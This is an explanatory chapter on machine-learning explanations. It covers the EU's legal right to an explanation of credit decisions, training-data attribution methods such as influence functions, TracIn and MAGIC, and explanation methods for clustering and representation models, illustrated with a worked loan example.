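Plausibility doesn't clearly help either. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) had beginners play a game that required learning how a system worked. Players learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from more plausible ones. This result may not carry over to loans, because the game was abstract and players had no background knowledge that an implausible counterfactual could contradict. Neither experiment tested whether real applicants who follow a counterfactual later get the loan, which is the main purpose of recourse.

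### The right to an explanation in Europe

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues held that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. They proposed counterfactuals partly as explanations that companies could provide voluntarily. The EU's highest court has since interpreted the law differently.

The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ordered the company to explain the assessment properly, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce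 the order, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked for guidance on what the company owed her.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this gives them a right to an explanation of how the system worked and of the result it reached in their case. The explanation must let them understand which of their personal data the system used, and how, well enough to contest the decision.

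Neither sending the formula nor giving a detailed account of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had considered the formula part of the minimum disclosure. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently clear to tell CK to what extent a change in the personal data would have led to a different result.

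This comes close to endorsing counterfactuals, but the Court did not require them or mention any particular method. It left the judgment to the national court and listed this only as one possibility. A single counterfactual may also fall short of the duty to make clear which data the system used. Our lender's counterfactual omits the new account, which contributed to the score. The explanation would fit the ruling better if it also listed the data used and said that neither clearing the missed payment nor reducing the debt would have been enough alone.

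Companies can't avoid the duty just by invoking trade secrets. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that they must show the allegedly secret information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rest on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. A person who considers that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.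 Unlike the GDPR right that CK relied on, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover a loan officer's decision made with the help of a score. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but it is unclear how much effect it has yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, so the postponement does not cover it directly. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes. One could argue that the right already exists, or that it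 has nothing to apply to until the classification rules take effect.

If a high-risk system was on the market before the Chapter III rules begin to apply, the amended Act generally binds its operators only once the system's design changes significantly. On a plain reading, a bank could keep using an existing credit model after December 2027 without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

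*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. For an applicant refused by a fully automated system today, the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation.

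## Influence functions: explaining a prediction by training examples

A counterfactual explanation changes the applicant's file and keeps the model fixed. Another approach keeps the file fixed and looks for the training examples whose removal would change the prediction most. The direct method is to remove each example in turn, retrain the model and compare the predictions, but a lender with 10,000 past files would have to train 10,000 more models. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) borrowed a technique from statistics that uses the existing model to estimate the effect of each removal.

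### Estimating a removal without retraining

Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters, θ, to minimise the average loss. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model fits example z. Its gradient, ∇L(z), lists its slope with respect to each parameter, whereas the gradients in earlier sections were with respect to input features. The Hessian, H, is a table of how fast each slope of the average loss changes with each parameter, so it describes the curvature of that loss.

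At the optimum, every slope of the average loss is 0. If we give example z a small extra weight ε, its gradient upsets this balance, and the parameters have to move by some amount Δ to restore it. Moving by Δ changes the slopes of the average loss by about HΔ, so

HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Each of the n training examples has a weight of 1/n, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The parameters then change by about (1/n) · H⁻¹∇L(z). Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on the instance, z_test, gives

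change in the instance's loss ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive value means that removing z would raise the instance's loss. If we compute that loss for the label the model predicted, a positive value means that z supported the prediction, and the model would be less confident without it. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight to z rather than removing it, so their values have the opposite sign.

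### Ten loan files

Suppose a lender estimates a refusal rate from ten past files, six refused (y = 1) and four granted (y = 0). The model has one parameter, the estimate θ, and the loss is (θ − y)². The best estimate is 0.6. The gradient for a refused file is 2 · (0.6 − 1) = −0.8, and the Hessian is 2. Removing a refused file should therefore change the estimate by about (1/10) · (−0.8)/2 = −0.04. Refitting without that file gives 5/9, or about 0.556, a change of about −0.044.

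The last two columns show the effect on the loss for a new applicant with the label "refuse".

| File removed | Estimate: predicted change | Estimate: actual change | Loss: predicted change | Loss: actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One refused | −0.04 | −0.044 | +0.032 | +0.038 |
| One granted | +0.06 | +0.067 | −0.048 | −0.049 |

The predictions for the estimate are a tenth too small because the formula uses the curvature of all ten files, although only nine remain. Using the curvature of those nine gives the exact answer here. This correction is called a Newton step, and statisticians have studied it since at least 1981, according to *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025).

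The predicted effects on the loss sum to zero, since 6 · 0.032 equals 4 · 0.048. This happens at every exact optimum, because the training gradients sum to zero there. Influence scores therefore rank examples but do not satisfy completeness.

### Similar examples and influential ones

A simpler explanation lists the training examples most like the instance. One can compare the raw inputs, but it is more useful to compare their representations, which are the lists of numbers a network encodes them into. These nearest neighbours are quick to find and easy to understand, and the search needs no labels, so it also works for unsupervised models. But a similar example may have had no effect on the prediction.

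Influence differs from similarity in two ways. An example that the model fits badly has a larger gradient and therefore more influence. The inverse Hessian also gives more influence to an example that moves the parameters in a direction that barely raises the loss on the other examples. Koh and Liang showed this with a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a 7. With it, many turned out to be harmful, because the model treated them as very different from the instance.

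They also compared two classifiers that correctly labelled the same photograph of a fish. The first relied on distances between pixels, and its influential training images were those closest to the photograph in pixel values. Most of the fish images among them supported the correct label, and most of the dog images counted against it. For the second, a neural network, distance mattered much less, and some of the most helpful images were of dogs.

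The main obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has about 650 trillion entries for an image network with 25.5 million parameters. Koh and Liang avoid storing it by approximating the product H⁻¹∇L(z_test) directly. They compute this product once for each instance being explained and multiply it by the gradient of each training example.

### TracIn: crediting each training step

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which doesn't need a Hessian. TracIn tracks the loss on the instance being explained during training and credits each training example with the reductions in that loss that occur when the model trains on it.

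Suppose the lender's estimate starts at 0, and each training step moves it by 0.1 times the gradient, in the direction that lowers the loss. The first file was refused and has a gradient of −2, so the estimate rises to 0.2. The loss for "refuse" falls from 1 to 0.64, and the file gets a credit of 0.36. If a granted file comes next, the estimate drops to 0.16 and the loss rises to about 0.71, so that file gets a credit of −0.07. The credits sum to the total fall in the loss, which is the completeness property with the untrained model as the baseline. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore calls TracIn the counterpart of integrated gradients for training examples.

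This ideal version depends on the order of training. If the granted file had come first, it would have received no credit, because the estimate was already 0. It also requires knowing the instance before training starts, and networks normally train on batches of examples, so the change in loss at each step has no obvious division among them. The practical version uses checkpoints, copies of the model that developers save during training:

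TracIn(z, z_test) = Σ ηₖ · ∇L(z, θₖ) · ∇L(z_test, θₖ)

The sum runs over the checkpoints, θₖ denotes the parameters at checkpoint k, and ηₖ is the step size. A positive product means a training step on z would also lower the instance's loss. Examples with positive scores are called "proponents" and those with negative scores "opponents". The choice of checkpoints matters because the gradients are small late in training. In one test, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final checkpoint did.

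Garima and colleagues argue that when the data contain copies, their question is better than asking about removal. Removing one of two identical files may change nothing, even though the pair had a large effect. One-at-a-time removal had the same problem with the missed payment and the high debt.

| Method | What the user sees | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Training examples ranked by how much removing each would raise or lower the loss | Finding the data behind an error |
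| TracIn | Proponents and opponents of the prediction | Finding wrong labels; debugging models with saved checkpoints |
| Nearest neighbours | The most similar training examples | Showing comparable cases |

Developers can use such lists more easily than applicants can, since a lender can hardly show one customer another's loan file.

### Finding faults in the training data

Koh and Liang deliberately skewed the training data of a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. The data covered about 20,000 patients, of whom 24 were children under ten. They removed 20 children who had not been readmitted. Of the four children left, three had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children. Its coefficients did little to explain why, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. But for one misclassified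 child, the influence scores of the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as large as the next highest.

To find wrong labels, one can compute each training example's self-influence, which is its influence on its own loss. A mislabelled example tends to score high because the model can fit it only by making an exception. Garima and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They changed the labels of 10% of the photographs, giving each the wrong label to which a trained network assigned the highest probability, and trained a new network on the corrupted data. They then ranked the photographs by self-influence and counted the wrong labels near the top.

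In the first 20% of the ranking, TracIn found more than 80% of the wrong labels. Influence functions found less than 50%, as did representer points, which explain a prediction by comparing the instance's representation with those of the training examples. Checking photographs at random would have found about 20%. All three methods used only the network's last layer, so the result may not hold for influence functions computed over the whole network. The test also measures how well a method finds unusual examples, which is useful for cleaning data but doesn't show that the method correctly explains the prediction for a new input.

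### Why deep networks break the derivation

Comparing the estimates with the results of real retraining is a more direct test. In Koh and Liang's experiments, the two matched closely for logistic regression and had a correlation of 0.86 for a small image network with 2,616 parameters. The estimates were much less accurate for larger networks.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single optimum and that the Hessian has an inverse. Both assumptions fail for the ten loan files if we write the refusal rate as a + b and let training adjust both numbers. Every pair that sums to 0.6 fits equally well, so there is no single optimum. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss has no curvature in that direction and the Hessian has no inverse. The usual remedy, damping, adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.001, the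 predicted effect of removing a refused file is still −0.04, but with λ = 1 it shrinks to −0.032.

Every optimum in this example makes the same prediction, but a deep network's optima can differ in their predictions, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compares influence estimates with the results of removing each example and continuing training. It measures agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the examples in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For a tiny network trained on measurements of iris flowers, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that adds curvature to the loss. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse and the correlation fell to 0.51. On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 for a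 small network and only 0.22 for the 50-layer ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, however, it was about 0.7 for some larger networks, and several had higher correlations without weight decay.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. But the retraining results were unreliable. Continuing training without removing any photographs lowered the loss on one of the two images by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph in 1.2 million, so the low correlations don't show how much of the error came from the influence function.

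### An accurate answer to another question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that influence functions estimate something other than the result of retraining. They divided the mismatch into five parts:

1. Retraining starts from scratch, while the formula starts from the trained model.
2. Damping keeps the parameters close to their present values.
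3. Retraining may continue to improve a model that had not finished training.
4. The formula treats a curved response as a straight line.
5. Software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

In their experiments with neural networks, the first three parts caused most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues call these gaps rather than errors, because each reflects a different question. They built the three into a new target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it, one starts from the trained parameters θˢ and minimises

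average of D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖²

D measures how far the new predictions on the training data are from the current ones. The middle term removes the contribution of example z, and the last term keeps the parameters close to θˢ. For the ten loan files without damping, this gives 0.556, the same as retraining. For neural networks, the two results differ widely, as their rank correlations with influence estimates on handwritten digits show.

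| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each figure rests on only 20 removed examples, but the pattern is clear. The reply is convincing for debugging, where developers want to know which examples shape the present model and the effect of longer training would obscure this. It doesn't help someone who needs to know what the lender's model would have predicted without certain files in its training data. The method fails to answer that question when its estimates have almost no correlation with the results of retraining.

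### Following the whole training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) comes much closer to the results of retraining. It treats training as one long calculation and computes how the final loss changes with the weight of each training example. This takes a backward pass through every training step, much as backpropagation passes through every layer. The method does not require the model to be at an optimum, and it does not use an inverse Hessian.

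The linear datamodeling score measures how well a method predicts the effect of removing training data. To compute it, one retrains the model without each of many random subsets of the data and takes the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it scored 0.97 on the effects of fine-tuning data, while earlier methods did no better than chance. The test keeps the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed. This suits MAGIC, which explains one particular training run, better than older methods, which estimate an average over runs.

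MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, so the usual training procedure may need adjusting. Its estimates become less accurate as more data are removed, because it extrapolates linearly. Its greatest drawback is that explaining each prediction takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this computation by sending combinations of predictions through the training run together. The table shows the scores of their method, SPELL, for 500 predictions with 1% of the data removed.

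| Passes back through training | CIFAR-10 network | Fine-tuned language model, 92 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| 100 (SPELL) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 50 (SPELL) | 0.34 | 0.39 |

SPELL also needs a forward pass for each backward pass. It outperformed the other low-compute methods in the comparison, but using a fifth of the backward passes still lost about half of the accuracy.

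### Language models

A language model is a classifier whose labels are the possible next tokens, so the same methods apply. The near-perfect scores above are only for fine-tuning, which used just 2,048 examples for the 92-million-parameter model. *STRIDE* (2026) tests attribution for pretraining, the much longer first stage, on models with up to 1.38 billion parameters, trained on up to 18.2 billion tokens. TracIn scored between 0.09 and 0.15, and RDS, which compares representations, scored about 0.07. The paper's new method scored higher than both, and the paper reports that it runs more than ten times as fast as the best earlier methods.

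Retrieval tests instead check whether a method finds training examples already known to matter. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus after removing all the sentences they could find with a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test cases that only the full model got right and checked how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential came from the removed set. The results below are for the larger models, trained on about five billion tokens.

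| What the model had learned | Best share of the top ten from the removed set |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "there are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions; words such as "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, general text collection | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

A low share doesn't always mean the method failed. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain the reflexive pronoun, but the model may still learn from it that "boy" goes with masculine words. The evidence is less encouraging for facts, because with one influence method on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France.

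Keyword search found the reflexive pronouns perfectly. It did worse than the best influence method on facts, partly because the test compared a correct sentence with an incorrect one that differed only in the answer, so the search had little more than the answer word to match. It improved substantially when it could use the whole correct sentence.

The same difficulty with facts occurs in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Developers can therefore use influence scores to choose which training texts to read first, but the scores are too unreliable for deciding whose writing deserves payment for a model's answer.

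## Why methods built for labels did not carry over to unsupervised models

Nearly every explanation so far accounts for a number the model assigns to a label, such as the score for "refuse" or the probability of "wolf". Many unsupervised models produce no such number.

A clustering model sorts inputs into groups it finds in the data and outputs a group number for each instance. Nobody decides beforehand what cluster 14 should contain, as they do for a label such as "spam". An anomaly detector outputs a score for how unusual the instance is. Representation learning produces an encoder, whose output is a list of numbers, often hundreds long, called a representation. One way to get an encoder is to train an autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers with the encoder and rebuilds the picture from that list with a decoder. Developers then usually discard the decoder and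 use the representations for other tasks. Another way is contrastive learning, which trains the encoder to give similar representations to two altered copies of one picture and dissimilar ones to different pictures.

The difficulty comes from the model's output, not from training without labels. A language model learns from unlabelled text but still works as a classifier of next tokens. The inner layers of an ordinary classifier output representations that are as hard to explain as those of an autoencoder.

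### Where the methods needed a label

Feature attribution explains one number at a time. For a classifier with ten labels, the user picks the score of the predicted label. A user could also compute SHAP values for the 37th of an encoder's 512 outputs, but they would mean little to someone who doesn't know what a high value of that output represents. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives this as the reason existing methods need more than a trivial extension. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the same obstacle.

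Clustering has a milder version of the problem, because whether an instance belongs to cluster 14, for example, can be treated as a label. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* that LIME can explain any function of this kind. They object that running the model many times is slow when inputs have many features, and that local perturbations can miss features that change the assignment only in combination. Gradients don't help either, because a cluster assignment, like a yes-or-no decision, usually stays the same when the input changes slightly. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that explanation methods for classifiers often need the continuous score instead of the final label.

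Influence functions and TracIn need a loss, which for a classifier depends on the correct label. An autoencoder's loss needs no labels because it measures the error in the rebuilt picture. But Crabbé and van der Schaar note that this error depends on the decoder as well as the encoder, and the user wants to explain only the encoder. Contrastive losses are even harder to use because they compare pairs of inputs, so a single instance has no loss of its own.

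Relevance propagation needs a network with layers, and many clustering models have none. K-means, for example, stores one centre per cluster and assigns each instance to the nearest centre. According to Kauffmann and colleagues, the fast methods for networks did not apply to k-means because it lacks layers.

Two more reasons are plausible, but they are inferences that these researchers do not make. One is that the standard tests of an explanation also rely on labels. Lin and colleagues note that the deletion test typically tracks the probability of a label. Without labels, researchers had no ready-made way to show that a new method worked, which may have discouraged them from developing one.

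The other reason is demand. Burkart and Huber, whose survey covers only supervised learning, cite a lender's legal obligation to say why it refused credit and the need to defend automated decisions in court. These duties concern decisions about individuals. Classifiers make most such decisions, while clusters and representations are more often intermediate steps. Scientists who use clustering to discover structure in data have no legal right to an explanation, but Kauffmann and colleagues argue that they badly need one, because a list of typical members does not reveal which features make them typical.

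An anomaly score is a single number with a known meaning, so any model-agnostic method can explain it. Anomaly detectors therefore avoid the main obstacle, which is the lack of a meaningful output. If explanations of them were also rare, that obstacle can't be the only reason methods built for labels did not carry over to unsupervised models.

The size of the imbalance is harder to establish than its existence. Kauffmann and colleagues call earlier research "overwhelmingly focused" on supervised learning, and Crabbé and van der Schaar say that earlier methods deal "almost exclusively" with supervised learning. Both teams were introducing methods to fill the gap, so they had a reason to emphasise it. The large counts of papers mostly measure other things. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) covers 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that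 introduced an explanation method. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues report that most of the methods explain single predictions and that feature importance is the most common type of explanation. These findings fit a field built around classifiers, but they don't measure the share of methods that explain unsupervised models.

### Explaining a whole representation

Crabbé and van der Schaar avoid choosing one entry of the representation by combining them all. If f(x) is the representation of the instance and x̃ is a perturbed input, they explain the function

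g(x̃) = f(x) · f(x̃) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · fⱼ(x̃)

The function g is the inner product of the representations of the instance and the perturbed input. It is large when the perturbed input's representation still has high values in the entries where the instance's does. Entries that are 0 for the instance do not affect it. Since g returns a single number, SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods can explain it without modification.

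Suppose the lender trains an encoder on its files without the decisions, and the encoder turns each file into h = (x1 + x2, x3). The applicant with all three marks has the representation (2, 1), so g(x̃) = 2(x̃1 + x̃2) + x̃3. With the empty file as the baseline, the missed payment gets 2, high debt gets 2 and the new account gets 1. These attributions sum to 5, the squared length of the representation (2² + 1²). The general rule, the counterpart of completeness, is that the attributions sum to the squared length minus the value of g at the baseline, which is 0 here.

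Instead of a label, the user supplies only the instance itself and the usual baseline. A score of 2 for the missed payment therefore means that this fact strongly affected the file's position among the representations, but it doesn't show whether that position is good or bad for the applicant.

The attributions also depend on the scale of each entry. An encoder that stored the new account as 10 · x3 would hold the same information, but the attributions would be 2, 2 and 100. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that symmetries of the representation space, such as rotations, leave the attributions unchanged. Stretching a single entry is not such a symmetry because it changes the inner products.

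One approach to example importance for unsupervised models keeps the training loss but differentiates it only with respect to the encoder's parameters, treating the decoder as fixed. The user therefore has to specify which parameters matter. The approach does not extend in any obvious way to contrastive losses, so for models trained with them the remaining options are nearest neighbours and other methods that compare representations.

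### Tests of label-free importance

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on a denoising autoencoder for handwritten digits, an autoencoder for heartbeat recordings, and a contrastive model, SimCLR, for small photographs. Replacing the top-ranked pixels or time steps with baseline values moved the representation much further than replacing random ones, and integrated gradients found the most influential features for all three models. This test needs no labels, but to check example importance, they counted how often the top-ranked training examples had the same label as the instance. The most important examples shared its label much more often than the least important ones, and comparing representations usually worked better than using the loss.

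They also used the method to test whether encoders trained on the same digits for different purposes rely on the same pixels. One autoencoder learned to copy a picture, another to remove noise from it, and a third to fill in a missing part. A fourth network learned to classify the digits with labels. The heat maps of any two networks had correlations between 0.31 and 0.44, about as high as those between two people's eye movements over the same picture. The classifier's maps were no more different from the autoencoders' maps than those were from each other. The rankings of training examples were much less correlated, at 0.10 to 0.12 among the autoencoders and 0.06 or 0.07 between an autoencoder and the classifier. The difference between these two sets of figures is small, since the figures varied by up to 0.04 between runs.

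Adding up all the entries would lose information if each entry had its own meaning. Disentangled autoencoders are trained with a penalty, whose strength is called β, that encourages each entry to track one property of the picture, such as an object's position or size. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 of them on each of two data sets and drew a separate heat map for every entry. The maps were hard to interpret. For example, one entry responded to the inside of a square in one picture but only to its edges in a similar picture. A higher β did not reliably make the entries' maps more distinct, and on pictures of simple shapes it made them more alike.

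The edges of a shape reveal both its position and its size, so two entries can track different properties while using the same pixels. Adding up their heat maps loses little in such cases. However, heat maps show only which pixels the encoder used, and finding out which properties it encoded from them requires another kind of explanation.

### Rewriting a cluster model as a network

Before the work of Kauffmann and colleagues, the few methods for explaining clusters mostly trained a decision tree to imitate the clustering and then explained the tree. A small tree is easy to read but may imitate the clustering poorly. Kauffmann and colleagues instead proposed neuralization-propagation (NEON), which converts the cluster model into an equivalent neural network without any training, then applies a form of relevance propagation.

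For k-means, let μ_c be the centre of the instance's cluster and μ_k the centre of a rival cluster. The instance belongs to c if it is closer to μ_c than to every rival centre. The margin over one rival is the difference between the squared distances:

h_k = ‖x − μ_k‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖² = w_k · x + b_k

with w_k = 2(μ_c − μ_k) and b_k = ‖μ_k‖² − ‖μ_c‖². The squares of x cancel, so each margin is a linear formula, which one layer of a network can compute. A second layer takes the smallest margin, f_c = min h_k, and the instance belongs to cluster c exactly when f_c is above 0. The network makes the same assignments as k-means but also gives a score that the methods for classifiers can explain.

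With only one rival, feature i receives

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − mᵢ) · wᵢ

where m is the midpoint between the two centres. Take the centres (0, 0) and (4, 1) and the point (1, 0). Its squared distances are 1 and 10, so it belongs to the cluster around (0, 0) with a margin of 9. Here w is (−8, −2) and m is (2, 0.5), which gives (1 − 2) · (−8) = 8 for the first feature and (0 − 0.5) · (−2) = 1 for the second. The two centres lie much further apart on the first feature, so it accounts for most of the margin.

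Kauffmann and colleagues prove that with two clusters these are the Shapley values for a baseline at the midpoint. The margin there is 0, so it is a natural baseline for explaining why a point belongs to one cluster instead of the other. A baseline of zeros would be a poor choice here because (0, 0) is the cluster's own centre, where the margin is 17. The attributions would then be −8 and 0, and would explain why the point belongs to its cluster less firmly than the centre does.

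With several rivals, each gets a share of f_c in proportion to exp(−β · h_k), so the nearest rivals count most. This β is unrelated to the one for disentangled autoencoders. Suppose a third cluster is centred at (0, 4), and the point's margin over it is 16. The smallest margin is still 9. With β = 1/9, the rival at (4, 1) gets 69% of this margin and the rival at (0, 4) gets 31%. The third centre differs from the point's own centre only in the second feature, so that feature receives the whole 31%. The final attributions are about 5.5 and 3.5 instead of 8 and 1.

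The cluster takes the place of the label, and the rival clusters serve as the baseline. The user only has to choose β, which Kauffmann and colleagues suggest setting to 1 divided by the average f_c in the data. However, the explanation is always relative to the rival clusters. A biologist can use it to see which genes separate a sample from the neighbouring clusters, but still has to work out what the cluster means.

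Other cluster models need larger networks. Kernel k-means can form clusters with curved borders by comparing the instance with several representative points in each cluster. Its network has four layers and grows with the square of the number of those points, so Kauffmann and colleagues recommend about ten per cluster. In deep clustering, k-means runs on the representations produced by an encoder, so the rewritten k-means is added after the encoder and relevance passes back through both to the pixels. For algorithms based on other principles, such as DBSCAN, one has to fit a kernel k-means model to the finished clusters and explain that model instead. This brings back the risk that the fitted model relies on different features from the original.

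*Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500* (2022) applies the method to stock-market data. It notes a practical limitation. Each network tests membership in only one cluster, so explaining all the assignments takes as many networks as there are clusters.

### How well the cluster explanations did

Kauffmann and colleagues tested NEON on 16 clusterings. They started from an empty input, added the instance's features in order of attributed importance, and recorded how soon the model assigned the input to the right cluster. A score of 100 would mean that the model chose the right cluster from the start. The table shows five of the results.

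| Clustering | Random order | Square of each value | Removing one feature at a time | Integrated gradients | NEON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, k-means, 6 clusters | 75.7 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 79.5 | 82.8 |
| Wine, k-means, 6 clusters | 78.4 | 85.0 | 77.0 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Sales, kernel k-means, 6 clusters | 82.3 | 87.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 87.2 |
| Photographs, deep clustering, 10 clusters | 58.7 | 68.5 | 75.7 | 70.8 | 85.8 |
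| Photographs, deep clustering, 1,000 clusters | 23.0 | 32.5 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 23.4 |

NEON had the highest score in 14 of the 16 settings. On the k-means data sets, ranking features by removing them one at a time did about as well as ranking them at random because, as in the loan puzzle, several features together usually keep a point in its cluster. With 1,000 clusters of photographs, NEON was barely better than chance at its standard parameter values, but changing one parameter of the relevance rules gave it the highest score again.

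The method in the "square of each value" column ignores the clustering and ranks features by how far they are from zero. It scores close to NEON on several data sets and slightly higher on the sales data, so a high score on those data sets is weak evidence that an explanation describes the model. The deep clustering with ten clusters provides stronger evidence, because NEON leads by ten points there.

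Explanations can also show that a quality score is misleading. Kauffmann and colleagues clustered messages from 20 mailing lists of about 1996. The clusters agreed only 32% with the actual lists, where 100% is a perfect match, which is low enough to reject the clustering by the usual standards. Yet NEON showed that two messages from different lists, one about Windows and one offering goods for sale, were grouped together because both discussed versions of DOS and Windows software, which is a sensible reason to group them. But the researchers picked these messages by hand, so the example doesn't show how many of the other mismatches were equally sensible.

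### COCOA: like these, unlike those

Lin and colleagues object that label-free importance can show only what makes the instance resemble itself. Someone looking at a picture of a dog may instead want to know what makes its representation similar to those of other dogs, or of cats. They also object that a feature can score highly just because it separates the picture from meaningless noise.

Their method, contrastive corpus attribution or COCOA, asks the user for two sets of examples. The corpus contains the examples whose resemblance needs explaining, and the foil contains the examples to compare them with. COCOA explains

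average of s(x, c) over the corpus − average of s(x, v) over the foil

where s is the cosine similarity of two representations, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths. As with label-free importance, the result is a single number, which any of the usual attribution methods can explain.

For the lender's encoder, suppose the corpus is a file with only the two serious marks, (1, 1, 0), and the foil is a file with only a new account, (0, 0, 1). Our applicant's similarity to the corpus is 0.45 higher than the similarity to the foil. Removing either the missed payment or the high debt lowers this difference to 0, while removing the new account raises it to 1.

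| Question about the applicant's file | Missed payment | High debt | New account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What puts it where it is? (label-free importance) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| What makes it resemble (1, 1, 0) more than (0, 0, 1)? | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.55 |
| What makes it resemble (0, 0, 1) more than (1, 1, 0)? | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.55 |

The last two rows use one-at-a-time removal because an empty file's representation, (0, 0), has no direction and so can't be the baseline for a cosine. The new account contributes mildly at first, but becomes evidence against the resemblance once the question includes a comparison.

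Lin and colleagues tested COCOA on two encoders trained without labels and on an inner layer of a supervised X-ray classifier. They restored the top-ranked pixels of a blurred picture and measured how probable the corpus's class became, using a classifier that takes the representations as input. Higher scores are better. The results below use RISE, an attribution method that hides many random parts of the picture.

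| Pictures | Corpus taken from | Random order | Label-free importance | COCOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | The instance's own class | 0.329 | 0.630 | 0.663 |
| Small photographs | Another class | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.107 |
| X-rays | The instance's own class | 0.624 | 0.704 | 0.840 |
| X-rays | The other class | 0.406 | 0.330 | 0.590 |

When the corpus came from another class, label-free importance did worse than a random order. It was at a disadvantage because it does not use the corpus. It identifies the features that make a dog picture resemble itself, which are unlikely to be the ones that make it resemble a cat. The rows where the corpus comes from the instance's own class are a fairer comparison, and in them COCOA's advantage is small for the photographs and considerable for the X-rays.

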